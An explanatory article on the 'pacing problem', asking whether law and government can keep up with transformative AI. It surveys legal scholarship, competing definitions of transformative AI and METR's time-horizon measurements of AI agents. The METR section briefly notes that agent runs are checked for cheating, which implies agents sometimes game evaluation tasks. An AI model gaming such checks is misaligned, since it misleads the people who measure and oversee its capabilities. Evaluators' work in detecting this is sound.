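# Transformative AI and whether governments can keep pace with it

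## What does it mean to say that governments cannot keep pace with AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are large and hard to reverse. Whether governments can cope with it is an open question in law and public policy, mainly because they usually make rules slowly. Legislators need time to understand a new technology, argue about it and vote. By then the technology may have changed, and people may have reorganised their work around it. This is a case of what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it.

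Most of the concern is about frontier models and AI agents. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, debug software and summarise a medical paper, whereas an older chess program could only play chess. Developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human help. It may create files, take actions on websites or hand work to other agents. A person normally reads a chatbot's answer before it has any effect, but an agent often acts without anyone reviewing its output first.

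Governments have five main instruments for dealing with such systems, and they work at different speeds. A legislature can pass a statute, which usually takes years. A ministry or agency can make a delegated rule, which is binding and relies on powers the legislature has already granted. This typically takes months to a few years. Regulators and prosecutors can start enforcing existing law at once, though a contested case may take years. Officials can also issue or sponsor soft law, meaning standards, codes and commitments that set expectations but that no government directly enforces. This can take only months. Finally, governments can spend money, usually on an annual budget cycle. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each for projects that protect societal systems. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão,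 Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that policy can enable activity as well as restrict it. Complaints about slow government are mostly about statutes and delegated rules.

### A complaint older than AI

Lawyers were writing about the legal problems of new technology long before computers. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) traces the idea that law falls behind technology through railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet; two treatises on American railway law were in print by 1858. In 1986 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, warned that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach says in a post on the Technology Liberation Front (2018) blog that "there has always been a pacing problem." According to the post, Wallach and others worry that the pace of change has increased sharply.

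The most cited modern statement of this view comes from Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that technologies are developing ever faster while the legal mechanisms for overseeing them are, if anything, slowing down. He expected that obsolete frameworks would govern some problems and that nobody would meaningfully oversee others.

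Part of the trouble, on his account, is that lawmakers write rules as if circumstances will not change. His textbook example, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), is an air pollution law. In 1990 Congress set progressively harsher requirements for American states with too much ozone in their air. It tied the scale of requirements to the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The statute also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years, but it did not allow for the limit changing. When the agency changed both the strictness and the form of the limit in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed.

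Wallach and Marchant (2019) later applied the idea to AI and robotics and put it more bluntly, arguing that traditional regulation will produce either no regulation or bad regulation. In their view, either the rules are not ready when a new application begins to affect people, or officials rush them out and they are obsolete almost immediately. That is probably too strong, because officials can also write a rule that is roughly right and fix it later. The evidence in Marchant's earlier chapter is also limited. He relies on counts of scientific output to show the speed of technology, such as the growth of a public database of DNA sequences from 606 entries in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. To show that law is slow, he offers cases that he calls anecdotal and a long list of experts who share his impression. Neither kind of evidence shows how often a law was needed but did not exist.

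Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. AI can therefore change while lawmakers are still negotiating how to govern it. The leaders of an annual scientific report on AI faced a mild form of the same problem. They announced an interim update in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explaining that a single yearly report could no longer capture the pace of change. A legislature can hardly expect to do better, since its laws must also win votes and survive lawsuits.

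### The argument in four premises

As a slogan, "governments cannot keep pace" is hard to assess. Written out as an argument, it looks like this:

1. AI capabilities change fast.
2. The effects of those capabilities reach society fast.
3. Public institutions respond slowly.
4. Some of what happens in the gap does serious harm and is hard to reverse.

The conclusion is that governments working at their normal speed will often act too late. A change counts as "hard to reverse" here only if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available.

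The argument depends on all four premises. If AI capabilities stopped improving tomorrow, governments would be late only once. They would still take years to write a rule, but the rule would fit when it came into force. Continuing change makes the lateness chronic. The change so far has been quick. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

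The claim that governments cannot keep pace with AI assumes that its effects on society arrive quickly, either through wide adoption or through the actions of a few users. If capabilities advanced rapidly in the laboratory but hardly affected anyone outside it, legislators would have time to respond. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) cites familiar figures on the speed of adoption: Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took two months. These figures support the assumption only weakly, because people can open accounts long before AI changes how a hospital or a bank works. But harm can come before wide adoption. A handful of people with a capable model might carry out a damaging cyberattack while most firms are still running trials.

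The best-known part of the argument is that institutions are slow. When an American appeals court ruled in 2001 on whether Microsoft had broken competition law, the conduct was already six years old. The judges said that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". If courts and agencies could respond within weeks, the other premises would matter much less.

Irreversibility gets less attention than the rest but matters more to the argument. Laws normally come late, and societies have ways of dealing with that. Courts award damages, companies recall products and legislators amend what they got wrong. Marchant and colleagues include a 2001 remark by a writer named Waldmeir that technology has always outpaced the law and the law has always caught up in the end, but that things could be different with technologies of unprecedented power. The whole argument depends on that possibility.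 If a company's chatbot overcharges its customers, a regulator who arrives three years late can still order refunds. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, no regulator can recall them once thousands of people have copies. The argument applies with full force only to irreversible cases like this, so it is narrower than the slogan that governments cannot keep pace with AI.

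### What counts as keeping pace?

People also use "keeping pace" to mean that a rule exists, that the rule fits the technology, or that somebody enforces it, and they rarely distinguish these meanings.

The existence of a government response is the easiest measure to check and the least informative. Members of the 118th US Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in two years, according to a count cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026). These bills show that Congress was active, but a bill binds no one until it passes.

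Keeping rules suited to the technology is harder. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in 2021, its draft covered systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. Then ChatGPT appeared, and Emborg recounts that in the last weeks of talks in 2023, negotiators were still fighting over how to include the most capable models. Compute thresholds, which impose duties on a developer once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount, may also be becoming outdated. Developers can now also improve results by letting a model use more computation while it works on an answer, and a threshold based on training does not count that.

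Courts can also strictly enforce a rule that no longer fits the facts. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Marchant and colleagues recount that researchers soon came to think half or more of all chemicals might produce tumours in laboratory animals at high enough doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

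Enforcement fails in the opposite way, when a rule is sensible but nothing ensures that anyone follows it. Marchant reports in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that he and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they would deliver what they promised. Binding rules have a different problem, because an inspector cannot enforce a duty without some way of checking whether the company has met it. Much of what AI developers know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal tests never leaves the company.

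So a minister who points to a new act and a critic who points to its lack of penalties may both be right. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots and other AI with a physical body, proposes a sensible minimum: to count as responding, a government must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, activate a funded adjustment programme or deliver material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

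### Does law have to be as fast as technology?

Many legal scholars think it is wrong to picture law and technology as being in a race. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), Bennett Moses complained that people say law cannot "keep up" without meaningfully defining the phrase. Most inventions don't require the law to change, because all conduct is already subject to it. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Her later article gives the example of the electric can opener, which saves time but requires no change to any statute.

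Dickinson takes this furthest. He argues that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and that the general law of contract, property and compensation for injury can handle AI as it handled earlier inventions. Statutes aimed at a particular technology tend to favour large incumbents and fix early guesses in law, so he thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". Fairfield also argues in *Runaway Technology* that law can keep up and is often far ahead of technology. Rinehart (2025) concludes in *The Value of Waiting* that when the gap widens, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

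This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks law should change as fast as software. Marchant accepts much of it, noting that stability is one of law's purposes and that premature rules can lock in inferior technology. Law sometimes even moves faster than science, as when American juries had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before researchers had adequate data.

But the objection does not refute the four-premise argument. Bennett Moses herself lists four kinds of legal problem that new technology creates: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how old rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose original justification no longer holds. AI companies are already subject to the general law that Dickinson has in mind, but Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether that law is suitable, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular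 design choices and partly because responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the firm that builds an application on it, the organisation that deploys it and the user. Judges can work through such questions case by case, but mostly after someone has been hurt, which is acceptable when money can repair the damage.

Dickinson's history is weakest here because his examples of overreaction come largely from media (print, comic books, film, radio and video games). They are a poor guide to AI, whose developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) takes a middle position that seems about right. Law changes continually through new statutes and interpretations, but AI that differs markedly from today's systems would bring the pacing problem back.

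A better test than relative speed is whether government acts before serious harm becomes hard to reverse. The test compares how long government takes to act effectively with how long it has before the damage can no longer be undone, both counted from the first credible sign of trouble. A six-year lawsuit over misleading advertising may pass because the customers can still get their money back, while a six-week delay may fail if a developer is about to publish a dangerous model. Any of the five instruments can pass, including an old statute that an agency enforces promptly, but a hasty rule that fails to address the harm does not.

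The test is hard to apply because the deadline is often visible only in hindsight. With AI, by the time good evidence of a risk exists, it may be too late to act on it, a problem policy writers call the evidence dilemma. Historians can date the point of no return for an older technology with some confidence, but officials dealing with AI have to estimate it, and they will disagree about which harms are serious enough to set a deadline.

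## What counts as transformative AI?

Officials who want to act before damage becomes permanent need some idea of which AI could cause change on that scale. The usual term for it, "transformative AI", comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. In 2016 it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, and in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained what kind of AI it had in mind. He named the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the developments that had mattered most to humanity, and argued that AI might bring about something similar.

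His rough definition of transformative AI is AI that leads to "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it passes at least one of three tests:

1. Research: AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later widely credit as the main driver of such a transition.
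2. Work: AI that can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
3. Direct use: surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The research test is about what a system is able to do, so human scientists might still work alongside it and get results faster that way than the system would alone. Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

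The 2016 date in Karnofsky's work test fixes a problem that affects similar proposals. The investor Vinod Khosla, for example, has suggested a threshold of AI doing 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. The draft paper *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) points out that the list of human tasks changes as machines take over some of them. The economy has probably already automated more than 80% of what people did at work in 1800, and people now do other things. A threshold that moves with the job market might therefore never be reached, however much AI does. Karnofsky's test avoids this because it measures AI against a fixed set of jobs, those of 2016.

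Readers often underestimate how large a change the rough definition requires. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, perhaps because business writers had spent years announcing a much smaller "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the chart, including those from the Black Death and both world wars, and the internet's effects fall far short of it.

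### Other ways to set the bar

Later writers changed the threshold, sometimes without making it obvious. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, wrote of AI abilities that might change people's welfare, wealth or power as drastically as "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution" did. Including nuclear weapons lowers the threshold considerably, because they changed how great powers deal with each other but did not make the average person several times richer, as industrialisation eventually did. A government worried about military surprise will find Dafoe's threshold more useful than Karnofsky's.

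*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) includes two more definitions in its survey. Zhang and Dafoe described systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution", which keeps Karnofsky's scale but only requires that such impacts be possible. The political scientist Michael Horowitz described AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. His definition is based on ability and sets no minimum effect on society, so a system could meet it without ever being used.

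The aircraft carrier shows that a technology's effects depend on how people use it as well as on what it can do. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 and expected its planes to act as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. All three navies had the same technology, so knowing what a carrier could do was not enough to predict what it would change.

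Economists have tried to replace the historical comparison with a number. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. This growth, the usual proxy for technological progress, is the part of economic growth that doesn't come from people working more hours or firms using more capital. If the historical average were 1% a year, total factor productivity would double in about 70 years. At 3% it would double in about 23 years, and at 5% in about 14.

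This test is easier to check than "comparable to the industrial revolution", but the result depends on which period the average covers. City Journal gives figures for a related measure, American output per hour of work, which grew by 1.5% a year between 2004 and 2022 and by 2.7% between 1950 and 1970. Five times the recent rate is 7.5%, which is less than three times the post-war rate, 8.1%. The same economy could therefore pass the strict version of the test when compared with the recent rate but fail the lenient version when compared with the post-war rate.

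Other observers use a much higher threshold. One proposal listed in a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is for output to grow by at least 30% a year, around ten times the average of the industrial age. At that rate, an economy would double in less than three years. The three economists don't endorse any single cut-off, because they think no indicator will have a sharp boundary. They would instead track a range of indicators, including wages, energy use and interest rates.

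Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek also sometimes define transformative AI by its abilities. For a 2025 conference, they asked other economists to assume that it already existed and work out the consequences. One description they offered, according to their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. It means millions of systems at or above the level of the world's best minds in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. A definition by ability makes sense here because economists can't predict AI's effect on growth from a definition that already includes that effect.

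### Irreversibility, breadth and extremity

All the definitions by effect so far depend on how big a change is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone focus instead on whether anyone could undo it. They treat a change as irreversible if its effects last a long time, revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. Since nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, they settle for "practically irreversible", which depends on what a motivated group could undo at the time.

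A technology can become practically irreversible because people depend on it. Nobody could now abolish electricity without huge loss of life, since hospitals and trade would stop working. A technology can also become practically irreversible by changing what people have reason to do. If governments dismantled every nuclear warhead, the knowledge of how to build one would remain, and every general would still have to plan for a rival who rebuilt first.

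A related idea is lock-in, which occurs when a technology becomes so widely used for some purpose that changing course is extremely difficult. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Once typists had learned the layout, manufacturers had a reason to keep making it, and once most machines had it, new typists had a reason to learn it. Many people now think other layouts would be better, but almost everyone still uses QWERTY. Although any one person can switch layouts on a modern computer in a few seconds, it would be hard to switch everyone, and that is the sense of "irreversible" that matters for policy.

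A keyboard layout like QWERTY may last for centuries without being important, so permanence alone doesn't make a change transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add two dimensions. Breadth is how many aspects of life and society a change affects, and extremity is how large the change is for its time. Combining these with practical irreversibility gives three levels.

| Level | Change required | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
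| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Software that people control in ordinary language, automated decision-making across many industries |
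| Radically transformative | Broad, practically irreversible and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

AI could also reach the highest level, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative", by reversing a trend that people had thought was permanent. Karnofsky calls this level "transformative AI", so a claim in a policy paper that transformative AI is near could refer to a change like the one electricity brought or to something like the end of most paid work.

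AI need not pass through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading, at least directly, to anything broader, while steam power did lead to broader change, for reasons historians still debate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone conclude that the most extreme effects of AI might arrive without smaller ones as a warning. A government that plans to wait for moderate disruption before preparing for severe disruption is assuming that the moderate disruption will come first.

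Irreversible changes can be good. Few people, for example, want to reverse electrification. The argument that governments are too slow for AI depends on changes being both harmful and hard to undo, but the definition of transformative AI requires only that they be hard to undo.

### Is algorithmic bias reversible?

The most debatable application of the framework is in a footnote, where Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, such as image-recognition or language software that works less well for some groups or treats them worse. They say they are not ignoring the problem, but argue that such prejudice must be reversible to a significant degree because humanity has made much progress against it in the past century.

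The exclusion is reasonable for a single biased system. If a bank finds that its lending model marks down applicants from one ethnic group, it can retrain the model or stop using it, and a court can order compensation. Some rejected applicants will have permanently lost a house or a business, but the framework is about the direction of whole societies, so a permanent loss to one person doesn't count as a permanent change.

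But it doesn't hold up well as a rule for the whole category. The decline of prejudice over a hundred years shows that people can reduce it eventually, but not that a motivated group could undo a particular form of it now, which the paper's own definition requires. Bias could also become locked in much as QWERTY did. Suppose many employers use similar hiring software, and its makers train each new version on the careers of the people the previous one selected. Rejected groups would have thinner work records, the next version would learn from those records, and no single employer could fix the data. The footnote doesn't settle the empirical question of whether this would last long enough to count.

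The same paper is also inconsistent about what can be reversed. It counts mass surveillance as potentially irreversible, though it says the outcome depends more on politics than on technology. But people have brought down repressive governments and opened the files of their secret police. If a century of progress is enough to make bias reversible, surveillance should be reversible too. It would be better to ask of both who could remove the system once it is in place, and whether the system would weaken those people. Surveillance looks worse by that test because it can be used against people who try to end it. Bias in a handful of products looks much better, and bias built into most of a country's hiring falls somewhere between.

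Something left out of the category can still be serious, since a reversible harm can be very large. Leaving it out means only that a government that acts late can still do some good.

### How the term differs from its neighbours

Two other terms often appear in the same discussions, and people use them loosely. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Both describe a machine's abilities, whereas transformative AI, according to the AI Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Transformative AI*, is about effects on humanity's well-being, through the economy, state power or international security.

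A system could fit either kind of term without fitting the other. Karnofsky imagined AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but can't do many things that an ordinary person can. Such AI would be transformative without being AGI. He expected that AGI or superintelligence would probably pass his work test, though a machine that could do any job but cost much more than human workers, for example, would fail it. A cheap machine that its owners never used would still pass the test, but it would not meet the rough definition, because it would change nothing.

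AGI also has no agreed meaning. Under the ordinary definition, a machine with the abilities of one capable person would be enough. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a guide from Keep the Future Human, the strongest category of general-purpose AI must have the combined abilities of large groups of top human experts, and "superintelligence" refers only to AI beyond that level.

Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for something like electricity or the steam engine, which starts with much room for improvement, spreads to many uses and sets off further inventions. This resembles the middle level in the table above, and many economists think AI is or is becoming such a technology. But the term doesn't cover everything that transforms a society. Nuclear weapons, for example, had an enormous effect on international relations but aren't a general-purpose technology. Some general-purpose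 technologies are also less consequential than the industrial revolution. A general-purpose AI model becomes a general-purpose technology in the economist's sense only if industries reorganise around it.

### Does the AI of late 2026 qualify?

AI has come much closer to Karnofsky's research test than seemed likely when he wrote it. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that specialists had sought for decades. This is original research, and almost all work in mathematics can be done on paper or a screen.

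Even so, AI does not pass the test. It would have to perform every function of human scientists in developing a technology, and most technologies need physical experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones, whose paper Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argues that physical experimentation, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. These limits matter least in mathematics, so AI was likely to do original work there first, and success there is weaker evidence about drug development or materials. The test also requires people to credit the resulting technology with a historic transition, which nobody can do yet.

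The work test is also unmet, though the evidence is less direct. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) report in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, that AI's effects on the labour market have been "relatively muted" in macroeconomic data so far, even as use has grown quickly. They acknowledge mixed evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations. Muted effects don't prove that AI lacks the ability, since employers take time to reorganise. But if AI could already do work worth over half of world wages, unaided and at a similar cost, firms would have a strong incentive to use it, and the data would probably show larger effects. The test also covers physical work such as farm labour, construction and care, which makes up much of the world's work, and progress in mathematics doesn't help much with it.

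The paper also models how AI might affect the economy by 2030 in three scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows by 15% a year, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper calls these effects transformative. Yet even in this scenario AI does less than half of cognitive work and no physical work, and growth is half of the 30% that the most demanding definition requires. AI could therefore cause severe disruption without meeting the older thresholds.

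Automating research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all of the model's three scenarios, because physical tasks still slow research down. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways faster research would speed up automation.

The direct use of AI in surveillance systems or weapons has not driven a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI surveillance may well have made it permanently easier for some governments to control their populations, but that is a lower level of transformation.

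Today's AI gets further on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale. Their definitions require only the potential for practically irreversible change, and they thought that the AI of several years ago already had that potential within single domains, if governments and armies used it widely enough. So AI clearly meets the narrow level. If the standard is change that has already happened, the case is arguable. Mathematics is a good candidate, because mathematicians can't go back to a world where machines don't prove major theorems, and a university that bans the tools will fall behind.

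The middle level is arguable too. Few economists would deny that AI has the potential to affect most important aspects of life. The main sign that it had done so would be a widespread rise in productivity, and the muted labour figures suggest that this hasn't happened, at least not yet. But economies often see little benefit from a general-purpose technology until firms have made many complementary inventions, so the lack of a rise is only weak evidence against AI. AI has not reached the radical level, and people disagree about whether today's AI has the potential to reach it.

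As of 2026, AI has also not met the economists' productivity threshold. Korinek and colleagues explore sustained growth at several times the historical rate as a possible future.

### A law cannot wait for history's verdict

These definitions are hard to use in a statute, because a law that imposed duties on developers of "AI comparable in effect to the industrial revolution" would apply too late to be useful. Karnofsky's rough definition covers AI that brings about a transition, and nobody can confirm that until the transition is well under way. His research and direct-use tests have the same problem, because they depend on what turns out to have been the most significant driver.

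The delay could be very long. Muehlhauser suggests that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. He thinks AI's effects could likewise be "locked in" well before they are visible. If so, the moment that matters for government comes before AI meets the definition, possibly decades before.

Economic statistics don't settle whether AI is transformative. Statisticians would need several good years to be sure that growth was sustained, and official figures may also miss much of what AI does. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that gross domestic product leaves out free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

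Definitions based on potential can apply in advance, but a law that used one would cover far too much, because almost any powerful system could cause irreversible change somewhere. Experts are also bad at recognising potential, and regulators who rely on developers' paperwork are unlikely to do better. Dafoe recalls that about ten years passed after Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin before a major funder recognised it as worth serious investment. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, and two years later they built the plane.

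Karnofsky's work test comes closest to something a law could use, because an official could in principle check in advance what a system can do and what it costs. But the official would have to list the world's jobs in 2016 and test AI on each of them, and the threshold is so high that most of the dangers would arise before AI reached it.

The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why the difficulty persists. People define AI in order to build it, study it or regulate it, and a definition that suits one purpose may fail at another. Regulation needs what the review calls *ex ante* clarity, meaning that developers can tell whether a rule applies to a model before they release it, and ideally before they build it. Its terms must also be precise, practicable and neither too broad nor too narrow. Writing "transformative AI" into a statute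 carries a further risk, because courts in many countries read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning. In 2018 the White House was already saying that AI was "quickly transforming American life", and a judge who took the word in that sense could apply the law to ordinary software such as a scheduling app.

Lawmakers therefore use stand-ins that they can measure beforehand, such as specific dangerous abilities or the amount of computation used in training. Stand-ins can fail too, which the review calls governance misspecification. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the starting threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. This was the right kind of measure, but ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the threshold six times in a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s had a gap from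 the start. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them into orbit.

The term "transformative AI" is more useful for deciding what governments should prepare for than for deciding which companies must file reports. A finance ministry can plan for a fall in workers' share of income without knowing whether it will happen, but a regulator needs a narrower term to impose fines.

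### Is the term too vague, or does it assume the outcome?

Even supporters of the term complain that it is vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare four earlier definitions and find them all ambiguous, asking what would count as a "radical" change in welfare or what it would mean to be comparable to the industrial revolution. Their own levels help, but people can still disagree about whether a change is "broad enough". The wider vocabulary for advanced AI is no tidier, with the Institute for Law & AI counting 101 definitions for 69 terms.

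Its review replies to a similar complaint about AGI by pointing out that nobody has settled the exact boundaries of "the environment" or "energy" either, yet environmental policy and energy policy are meaningful. The same reply works for transformative AI, up to a point. A country can have an environment ministry without defining the environment, but the ministry's rules cover things like sulphur dioxide and sewage, which it has to define exactly. The comparison therefore supports using the term for a research programme or a government strategy, but not in the operative part of a law.

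A more serious objection is that the term assumes the outcome. The abstract of the *Research Agenda* begins "As we approach Transformative Artificial Intelligence", which presents its arrival as a matter of time. The Institute for Law & AI warns that talk of future systems such as AGI can make them seem inevitable. Public debate then moves from whether companies should build them to how everyone else should cope with them. Another problem is that defining AI by its effects gives the technology credit for results that depend heavily on who uses it and how, as the aircraft carrier showed.

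Defenders can answer that defining transformative AI does not mean predicting it or treating it as inevitable. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and he wrote that the only defensible position on timing was one of very high uncertainty. Governments can prepare for transformative AI without predicting that it will arrive. The Institute for Law & AI adds a democratic reason to discuss ambitious systems, even for people who doubt that anyone will build them soon. Leading AI developers say they aim to build such systems, and the public is entitled to ask whether it shares that goal.

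This answer holds for the definition but not for everyone who uses it. Economists can legitimately ask colleagues to assume that transformative AI exists as a thought experiment, but a minister who reads the results may forget that they depend on that assumption. The safest habit is to say which level of change is meant, whether the claim is about potential or about something that has already happened, and how likely the speaker thinks it is. Two officials who disagree about the chance of another industrial revolution may still agree that AI could permanently change warfare or policing, which would give them enough to start working on.

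## How fast are AI and its effects on society moving?

The first two premises of the argument about slow governments, that AI capabilities change fast and that their effects on society arrive fast, need separate evidence. The evidence for the first is strong, although the tests that supply it are becoming less informative. Whether the second is true depends on the effect.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

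METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the "time horizon." An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. After checking the runs for cheating, METR fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success, p, to the time a person needs, t:

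log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log h − log t)

Here b sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon at a 50% success rate. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. The horizon at 80% success is much shorter, which is why the half-hour that Bengio and colleagues reported for "reliable" work in February 2026 is so far below the 50% horizons from the same period.

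A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. An agent with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, and the professionals it hires to do them start without prior context, as a new employee would. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

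The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has sped up. The doubling time was about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the doubling time at four to seven months for certain software tasks.

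On 20 November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented results for public models on a larger set of tasks. According to figures from The Information that Faisal (2026) repeats in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when it doubles every seven months.

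Even forecasters who follow these trends closely have underestimated them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours, a working week. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The pace could still slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Once this training takes up a large share of total computation, developers can no longer increase it so much faster than the total. The argument is sensible, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

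### Why the speed is becoming hard to see

Time horizon estimates for individual models are very imprecise. Cotra reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed how long a person would need. Before the November update, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks extend the range, but METR still states in the update's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

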